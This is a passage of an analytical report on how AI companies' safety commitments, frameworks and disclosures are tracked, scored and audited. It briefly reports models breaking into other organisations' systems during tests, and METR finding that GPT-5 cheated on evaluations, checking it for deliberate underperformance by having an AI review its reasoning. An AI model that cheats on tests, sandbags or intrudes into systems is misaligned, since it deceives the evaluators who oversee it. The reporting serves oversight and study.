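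The scores can also be too high. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when the same company did something that worked against the same goal. They also gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders' reports, although Stein-Perlman had criticised it on that promise five months before their cut-off date. OpenAI may have improved its scheme in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a lower standard than he did.

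Wang and colleagues were stricter about companies' own claims. Meta said it had shared information with others by publishing material about its models, but they gave Meta no credit for this because anyone could already read that material. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding bugs but did not specify that they covered its AI systems, so it did not earn the point.

This evidence doesn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies selling a product would do that anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the White House had partly asked companies to promise what they were already doing. Measuring the effect would require comparing the same companies before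 and after July 2023, or comparing them with similar companies that never signed.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments obtained at the Seoul summit, included a promise that was much easier to check because it required a document by a set date. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" and the steps the company would take to stay below them, and companies also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments.

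In their strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

Twelve of the twenty have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one before the summit, and Google published its first a few days before it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the week or so before the French summit. Five companies are unlikely to have finished such a document in the same few days by coincidence, so the deadline probably made some of them act. There is no comparably clear evidence that the 2023 promises led companies to act.

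The other eight are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories. IBM or Samsung might reasonably reply that they don't train models near the frontier, but then it's odd that they signed. None of the eight seems to have published a safety policy since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December, lists the same twelve companies as METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from early that year. In September 2026, Zhu (2026) still counted twelve in *Silent Revision*.

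xAI is a borderline case. It published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, revised it slightly ten days later and did not replace it until August. A strict reader would call that six months late.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the promises, applied a strict standard. It announced on 19 February that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met their commitments. This was accurate, but it put Mistral, which had published nothing, in the same category as Meta, which had published a framework. That would give little encouragement to a company deciding whether to publish one.

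### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published a safety framework on time, but critics later accused it of breaking the Seoul promises in its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, its most capable at the time, on 25 March 2025 and described the release as experimental. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google did not publish a model card, in which developers usually report their safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was short, and critics complained that it did not mention Google's safety framework.

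In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. It had said in the spring that it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a model card once the model was generally available.

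Google has the stronger argument about the wording, since the Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out their promises but set no date by which a report on a particular model had to appear. The critics are more persuasive about the purpose, because people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks ran whatever risks it posed without the information that was meant to accompany it. Calling the release "experimental" did nothing to reduce those risks. As long as a company can choose the label, it can also choose when its duty to report begins. Governments could prevent a repeat by requiring the report on the day the public first gets access, whatever the company calls the release.

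### What the frameworks contain

A company can also publish a framework on time and put very little in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

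These low scores don't mean that companies broke four fifths of their promises. No company agreed in Seoul to operate like a nuclear power station, and the benchmark comes from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders. It may be fairer to compare each company with its peers. A company that matched the best of them on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The biggest gap is in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Appointing a senior executive in charge of risk and setting up internal audit require no new science, but Anthropic is the only one of the twelve companies to describe something like that role in detail, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

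The grades bear directly on two of the companies' promises. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but Stelling and colleagues gave every one of them less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. Most of the frameworks weaken this Seoul commitment to something the company "may consider" or will do "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would decide. If a framework doesn't specify when the company must stop, nobody can show that the company failed to stop when required.

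Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they did, so a careless company with a thorough framework would score better than a careful one with a thin framework. The grades also go out of date whenever a company revises its framework.

Seven of the twelve companies had published at least two versions of their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 entirely new commitments as changes lowers that share to just under half.

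The companies' revisions differed a good deal. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of the old ones than it weakened. Google's latest revision also strengthened more than it weakened. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it significantly changed 60 existing commitments, weakening, removing or moving 56 of them. A weaker commitment is not always worse, since a company may drop a test that proved useless, but it would be surprising if three quarters of the changes were of that kind.

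Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision made clear what had changed. For 64% of the changes, it did not. In about half of those cases the account mentioned the general kind of commitment, which left 30% of all changes entirely unmentioned. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the speed of AI progress. It replaced that figure with a substantial acceleration over historical rates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI published no account of its changes. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit, but did not do so for its largest rewrite, in February 2026.

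Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes, and no second person coded them independently. Using Claude is a limitation because one of the companies in the study makes it. The models largely agreed with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker, but less about whether the company had announced the change properly. The finding that companies mostly loosened existing commitments is therefore more secure than the exact figure of 64%.

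### The G7 code of conduct

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of talks called the Hiroshima process. Its eleven points overlap heavily with the White House promises and cover risk management, data protection, technical standards and public reporting. Companies have not signed it as they did the other texts, so there is no list of firms that can be said to have broken it.

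The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, instead runs a voluntary reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Participating companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, report to the public, govern themselves, mark AI-made content, fund safety research and serve wider public interests. The OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, published that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several Japanese telecoms companies and some much smaller firms. Meta and xAI did not take part.

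The common questions are an improvement because a reader can read two companies' answers on the same subject side by side. But companies answer mostly in prose and choose their own examples. One may describe a policy and another a test, and they do not have to report any of the same figures. The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company loses nothing by not taking part. For now, the scheme is more useful for finding out what companies say they do than for ranking how well they do it.

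A company can make the comparison easier without waiting for the OECD. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments, including those from the White House, the G7 and Seoul, and describes what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they point out that the page gives only Anthropic's view of its own record. Such pages would still save outsiders a lot of searching. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and did not claim to have found everything, partly because companies often buried important ones deep in their websites or failed to summarise adequately what they had done.

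### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several of the companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. As Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

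1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

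The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House calls SpaceX in its later statements. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul. Wang and colleagues had scored both well above Nvidia, so the accord lacks two companies with comparatively good records of disclosure. It also includes no Chinese developers, although three had signed the Seoul text.

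Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Its text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

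This time the government did at least follow up. On 15 October a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle the technology, and it commissioned a report that will cover, among other things, the control and accountability of models. It also told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates, which Stan lists:

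| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How detailed the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What counts as the minimum |
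| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether anyone outside will see the result |

Wang and colleagues ended their study of the 2023 promises by recommending that the next set be precise, apply to the right companies, and allow the public to verify them. The accord is more precise and better targeted than the 2023 promises, but hardly any easier for the public to verify.

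Its dates make it more precise than the 2023 text, which had none. The Seoul deadline seems to have worked, so the new ones may too. But Seoul also showed that companies can meet a deadline with a document that commits them to little. A company could keep the December promise about auditors just by signing a contract, and the contract's terms will largely determine how independent the auditor is. The wording on the board committees is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. The promise to keep models from hacking into other systems, by contrast, is so absolute that one more incident would arguably break it.

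The accord is also better targeted than the 2023 White House commitments. The White House asked companies that trained few models of their own to guard model weights, and several of them scored zero on that commitment. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, so its four layers of control make sense for them. But it treats all six companies alike. Nvidia trains models but earns most of its money from chips, and it could do a great deal for safety through its choice of customers, which the accord does not cover.

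Outsiders will be able to verify very little. On 1 January they can see whether each company has announced its plan for technical controls and whether it has named an auditor, which is optional. The internal team and the auditor both report to the board, so outsiders can't see whether the controls work. Wang and colleagues had suggested that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they had done about each part of it. For the accord, that report would come at the end of March 2027, but none of the deadlines published so far requires one.

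## How are developers scored against each other, and do scores change their conduct?

Outsiders can build an index without the companies' cooperation, and they usually hope to influence the companies as well as describe them. A company that dislikes ranking below a competitor may disclose more or behave better next time, in which case the score works as a mild penalty.

Two indexes cover most of the leading AI developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what companies disclose about the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades how safely companies behave.

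### How researchers build an index

The third and latest edition of the Transparency Index came out in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they made it:

1. They wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators and asked outside reviewers to comment on them.
2. They contacted 23 companies and eventually scored 13, each on a single flagship model.
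3. They asked every company for a report answering all 100 indicators. Seven wrote one. For six others, the team searched public documents itself, with help from an AI agent.
4. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
5. They sent each company its provisional scores and let it argue, correct mistakes or disclose more.
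6. They added up the points, one for each indicator.

The indicators follow a model from its ingredients to its effects.

| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, data workers, computing power, energy, cost | 34 | 27% |
| Model | Design, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 30 | 46% |
| Downstream | Who uses the model and for what, usage rules, monitoring | 36 | 49% |

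One indicator scores how developers describe their models' capabilities. Until 2024, a developer earned the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues came to think that this rewarded descriptions as empty as "text generation". In 2025 they gave a developer the point only for listing the capabilities it had specifically trained for in post-training, the later stage that adapts a general model to particular tasks.

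Suppose a company's website says that its model is good at coding, mathematics and translation. The company would score 1 under the old rule but 0 under the new one, because readers can't tell whether it trained the model for those tasks or merely noticed that the model could do them. If the company also states which tasks it trained the model for, it scores 1. Seven of the thirteen companies earned the point in 2025.

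The reply stage has a large effect on the totals. On average, companies clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Some of these points corrected the researchers' oversights, and others came from new disclosures. A company that assigns someone to the index for a few weeks will score higher than an equally open company that does not reply.

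### What moved the averages

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Nine companies were scored in both 2024 and 2025, and six of those were also scored in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
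| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that the index changes what companies disclose. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators and the standard for each, but asked companies to report the information that the researchers had previously searched for themselves. Fourteen of the nineteen companies they contacted did so, and on average each disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators.

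Not all of this improvement was substantial. Several companies gained points by confirming that they used no human labour to create training data. The 2023 average was also probably a little low, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. People did all the searching in 2023, and when the team added an AI agent in 2025, it found material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. But several companies published for the first time how much computing they had used, and they probably wouldn't have done so that spring if nobody had asked.

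It is less clear whether the 2023 ranking shamed anyone. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini that suggests a way of finding out. Earlier research had publicly named three companies whose face-recognition systems worked much worse for some groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini retested those systems a year later, the gaps had shrunk considerably. They also tested two systems from companies that the earlier research had not named, and found gaps about as large as the first three had originally shown. These two systems gave some idea of what would have happened without the publicity.

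In the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the eight developers that had also been ranked in 2023 averaged 58.3, while the six newcomers averaged 57.5. If the 2023 ranking had pushed companies to prepare for the next one, the returning developers should have scored well above the newcomers. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers had volunteered and the list of indicators was already public. Still, it suggests that asking developers for a report raised scores more than embarrassment over the earlier ranking did.

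Interviews give a more favourable picture. In a 2022 study, Kogen examined the Ranking Digital Rights index, which in 2018 compared 26 large technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She read the organisers' internal documents, spoke to representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. This kind of research can show how an index works inside a company, for example by giving employees an argument to use with their managers, but it can't measure how much would have changed without the index.

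Much of the roughly 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from changes in which companies were scored, although the title of Stanford HAI's own summary, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), suggests an industry-wide retreat. The average for the nine companies in the table dropped from 55.3 to 49.2, which accounts for about six points. The other eleven came from changes to the list. The top scorer of 2024, a partnership that included Hugging Face, was gone, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI were new, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14.

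Even the six-point drop partly reflects changes in scoring rather than conduct, because Wan and colleagues replaced or revised most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were stricter, merged or split versions of old ones. A company could have lost points without changing its conduct, as in the capabilities example.

The source of the evidence also changed between the two editions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports for the earlier edition, but the team compiled them for the later one.

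Wan and colleagues tried to separate how much of the difference in scores came from secrecy and how much from the scoring method. They picked six indicators that depend on information a company must already have published, such as a log of changes to the model, which a researcher could find as easily as the company could. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others scored 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports had therefore published less, but the gap was much narrower than in the total scores.

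However, part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. Meta had published a detailed technical report on Llama 2, the model the index assessed in 2024, but released none for Llama 4, and its score fell by nearly half. IBM and Writer both scored higher under the new indicators, so the stricter rules did not make so large a fall unavoidable.

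### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Of the thirteen companies scored in 2025, the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. A score of 14 brings bad publicity, but hardly anyone would choose ChatGPT over Gemini because OpenAI had scored 80.

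The scores of companies with different customers support this to some extent. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and the public. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's legal and technical risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data, and its supplier has reason to answer. IBM advertises its models on this basis. But Amazon, which is in the business group, scored only 39.

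Secrecy may explain the pattern just as well. Disclosure is riskier when a company has more to hide from competitors or lawyers. IBM estimated that the model it submitted had cost $10 million to build, which is tiny by frontier standards, so its methods are worth less to a rival. Google told the researchers that publishing its computing figures alongside details of a model's design could reveal trade secrets. Several developers also face copyright suits over their training data. The five Forum members do worse than the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly better on downstream ones. Indifference to high scores would not obviously explain why they lose points mainly on data and computing.

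Researchers could test the two explanations against each other. The index team could write 20 new indicators, pick ten at random and announce in advance that only those ten would count towards the ranking, while still asking every company about all 20. The score itself would be motivating companies if they answered the ten scored indicators much more often than the other ten, but not if they answered both groups equally often.

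Testing the claim about high scores requires somebody to reward them. For example, a government could favor developers that score above 70 when it makes purchases. If Google and OpenAI then raised their scores from about 40 to 70, the missing incentive would have been the main obstacle. If their scores stayed the same despite the prospect of large contracts, secrecy would be the better explanation.

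The EU's AI Act offers a partial test because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the official template for this summary, and they expect the next edition to record an improvement. If the large developers publish what the law requires but no related information beyond it, that would suggest they could have disclosed the required information all along.

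### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how thoroughly a company and outside testers check its models for dangerous capabilities.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
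- **Safety frameworks:** how well the company's published policy identifies, measures and manages risks.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what the company publishes, which voluntary schemes it has joined and how it lobbies.

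The institute also sent companies a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. It gave all this material to seven academics and campaigners, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

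| Company | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Safety Index score | Transparency Index score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 31 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | not scored |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 18 |

The two indexes rank the eight companies they both cover in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the rankings. Anthropic is first in both, while Google and OpenAI swap places. The three most transparent companies of 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, don't appear in the Safety Index. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, and these three do not make models near the frontier.

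DeepSeek moves the most, from fourth of the eight to seventh. It earns transparency points by releasing its model weights for anyone to download and describing the model's design and some of the computing behind it. But it has no published safety framework, and the reviewers gave it an F in four of the six domains. Someone could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's record to OpenAI's for studying how a model works, but not for finding out whether a company tests for biological weapons before release.

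The panel can consider changes that don't show up in a count of published documents. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Under a yes-or-no indicator for having a safety framework, all four would have received the point both before and after these changes.

This discretion makes the grades hard to check. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or which indicators they cared about. A company that wants to move from a C to a B can't calculate what it would have to do. The letters and rankings also make small differences look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its score of 2.28 was 0.02 points below the boundary, and Z.ai ranks above Alibaba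 by 0.01 points.

Some of the indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable. A company could consider the ban unworkable and still run excellent tests. Reviewers are free to give such indicators little weight, but readers can't tell whether they did.

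In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". There is little sign so far that this pressure is strong. The four highest-ranked companies all loosened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, which had dropped from fourth to seventh, for the first time since the index began did not return the survey. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that deadlines under American and European law were approaching, so the grades cannot show whether Meta was responding to the rankings or the law.

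### How weighting can reverse a ranking

Every index depends on a judgement about how much each item matters. Here are two invented companies, scored out of 100 on two subjects.

| | Openness about training data | Safety testing | Total with equal weights | Total if testing counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 40 | **65** | 52.5 |
| Company B | 50 | 70 | 60 | **65** |

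Company A scores higher than Company B if the two subjects count equally, but B scores much higher if testing counts three times as much as the other subject, even though neither company has changed its conduct. How to weight the subjects depends on what the reader wants to know, so more careful scoring can't settle it.

An index that simply adds up points still gives some subjects more weight than others, because a subject with more indicators counts for more. The 2025 Transparency Index has twelve indicators on how developers acquire data and one on whistleblower protection. This weighting affects the ranking. Google scores 41 points and Amazon 39, but Wan and colleagues also calculate a percentage for each of fifteen major topics. Averaging those percentages equally puts Amazon ahead of Google, 42% to 40%, and Meta ahead of DeepSeek.

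A careful publisher would show how much each company's rank changes under several reasonable sets of weights. IBM would come first under almost any of them. The order of Google, Amazon and OpenAI depends much more on the weights, so a headline about one of them overtaking another would mean very little.

### Restaurant hygiene and heart surgery

AI indexes are too new, and cover too few companies, to show convincingly whether public scores improve conduct. Economists have studied the question for longer in other fields and found mixed results.

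In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, and now a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, studied the change. Cities within the county made the grade cards compulsory at different times, so the two economists could compare restaurants that had to display a grade with those that did not yet have to.

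Inspection scores rose after the cards were introduced. Where the cards were compulsory, an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5.7%, while restaurants with a C lost about 1%. Jin and Leslie also found suspiciously many scores at or just above 90, the minimum for an A, which suggested that inspectors were raising borderline scores. They therefore checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors couldn't influence, and found that these fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

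For years this was a favourite example of what a simple public grade can do. Then Daniel Ho, who now sits on the Transparency Index's advisory board, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen anyway once the outbreak ended. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent fall. They concluded that the 20% fall attributed to the grades did not hold up. The evidence that restaurants and customers responded to the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer people fell ill.

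Heart surgery is the standard example of how published scores can distort conduct. In the early 1990s, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. But surgeons can see signs of frailty that don't appear in the statistics, and can improve their scores by turning frail patients away.

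David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues investigated this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after publication. They followed all heart attack patients as well as all patients who had the operation, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on affect only the second group.

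Bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients compared with elsewhere. Patients' hospital spending in the year before admission, a rough measure of how ill they already were, fell by about 4% to 5%. Surgeons performed more operations, but the extra ones went to less seriously ill patients. The one benefit was that the sickest patients became more likely to reach hospitals suited to difficult cases. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

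Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate after bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' illness, had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Part of that fall may have come from changes in how hospitals recorded illness, because recording more illness lowers a hospital's adjusted death rate even if the same number of patients die. Green and Wintfeld found in 1995 that the share of bypass patients whom New York hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from about 7% to about 17% in two years. When Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

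### When AI developers can game a score

Restaurants and hospitals both improved their scores. How they did so matters to the public, because the easiest way to raise a score may not improve the work. A restaurant can earn several points by cleaning its kitchen, but the easiest way for a surgeon to raise a score was often to refuse a patient.

The easiest way for an AI developer to raise its score is usually to write something. In 2025 the Stanford team gave companies a sample answer for each transparency indicator, and IBM copied the format of almost every one. This made answers easier to compare, and the researchers behind a transparency index want companies to write fuller answers. The same behaviour would be more worrying on the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index. On its website, the institute advises companies how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its advice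 to DeepSeek and Mistral begins with publishing a full safety framework. A company could commission such a document in a month without changing how it tests its models.

Scored developers may avoid tests that might go badly, much as scored surgeons may avoid frail patients. A company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it, and have more alarming results to publish, than one that barely looks. One of the Safety Index's new indicators covers serious incidents and how each company responded to them. If reviewers count incidents, they will penalise the companies that investigate and disclose them most. Reviewers can avoid this by giving credit for finding and reporting a problem separately from judging the problem itself, and by treating an empty record from a company that publishes no tests as missing evidence.

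Developers also have more control over the evidence than restaurants do. Restaurant inspectors see the kitchen for themselves, while both AI indexes rely mostly on what companies publish or choose to submit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. Outsiders with inside access could check some of what is now taken on trust. When companies write a report, they also choose their flagship model in consultation with the Stanford team, so a good score for that model is weak evidence about their other models.

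Some developers can avoid a score. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index and received none. xAI and Midjourney did not write reports either, but the researchers considered them too important to leave out and gave each a 14. By contrast, in cities with compulsory grade cards, every restaurant had to display its grade. A company that has published little therefore does best by declining to take part, because it may then receive no score. Announcing the list of companies in advance and scoring all of them, whether or not they take part, would remove this incentive, although it would take the team many more weeks of searching.

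Finally, companies learn what they will be scored on, so an indicator that separates good developers from bad ones in its first year may become a formality by its third. Wan and colleagues sensibly made their indicators harder, but this left only nine that they could compare directly across all three editions. If they kept 40 or 50 indicators unchanged and replaced the rest as they stopped separating developers, readers could follow two totals, one for change over time and one for the current standard.

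The Transparency Index has probably improved disclosure about how companies protect their model weights, a subject on which they had said especially little. Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence of how most of the White House signatories protected theirs. In 2025, eight of the thirteen developers in the index disclosed their measures against theft. The two groups overlap only partly, but Wan and colleagues say that some of the disclosures were new and resulted from their own requests. Readers now know which precautions those eight companies claim to take, but they can't tell from a description whether the precautions would prevent theft.

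## Who verifies what companies report about themselves?

Someone from outside a company has to inspect its precautions to find out whether they work, and not just how well the company describes them. People in the field usually call this an audit, but they use the word for three jobs that need different access and support different conclusions. A company that has arranged only one can easily give the impression that it has arranged all three.

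| Job | Question | Access needed | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | The model, ideally with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | This version did or did not show a certain ability in these tests |
| Compliance review | Did the company do what its own policy requires? | Dated records, internal decisions, staff | The company followed its policy over a certain period |
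| Claim check | Is a published statement true, and does the evidence support it? | The data behind the statement, including data the company left out | The statement is accurate, misleading or unproven |

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. A model may cheat on such a test or do badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose, and revealed many instances of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR therefore relied partly on what OpenAI told it, even though it could test the model itself. Testing GPT-5, however thoroughly, also could not have shown whether OpenAI was following its safety framework.

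A compliance reviewer checks the company's conduct against its policy. When Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, a reviewer could have found the delay by comparing two dates against the policy, without running any tests. But the reviewer would have needed internal records and a way to know they were complete. A company can also comply fully with a policy that requires very little.

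METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report checked the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report.

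### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

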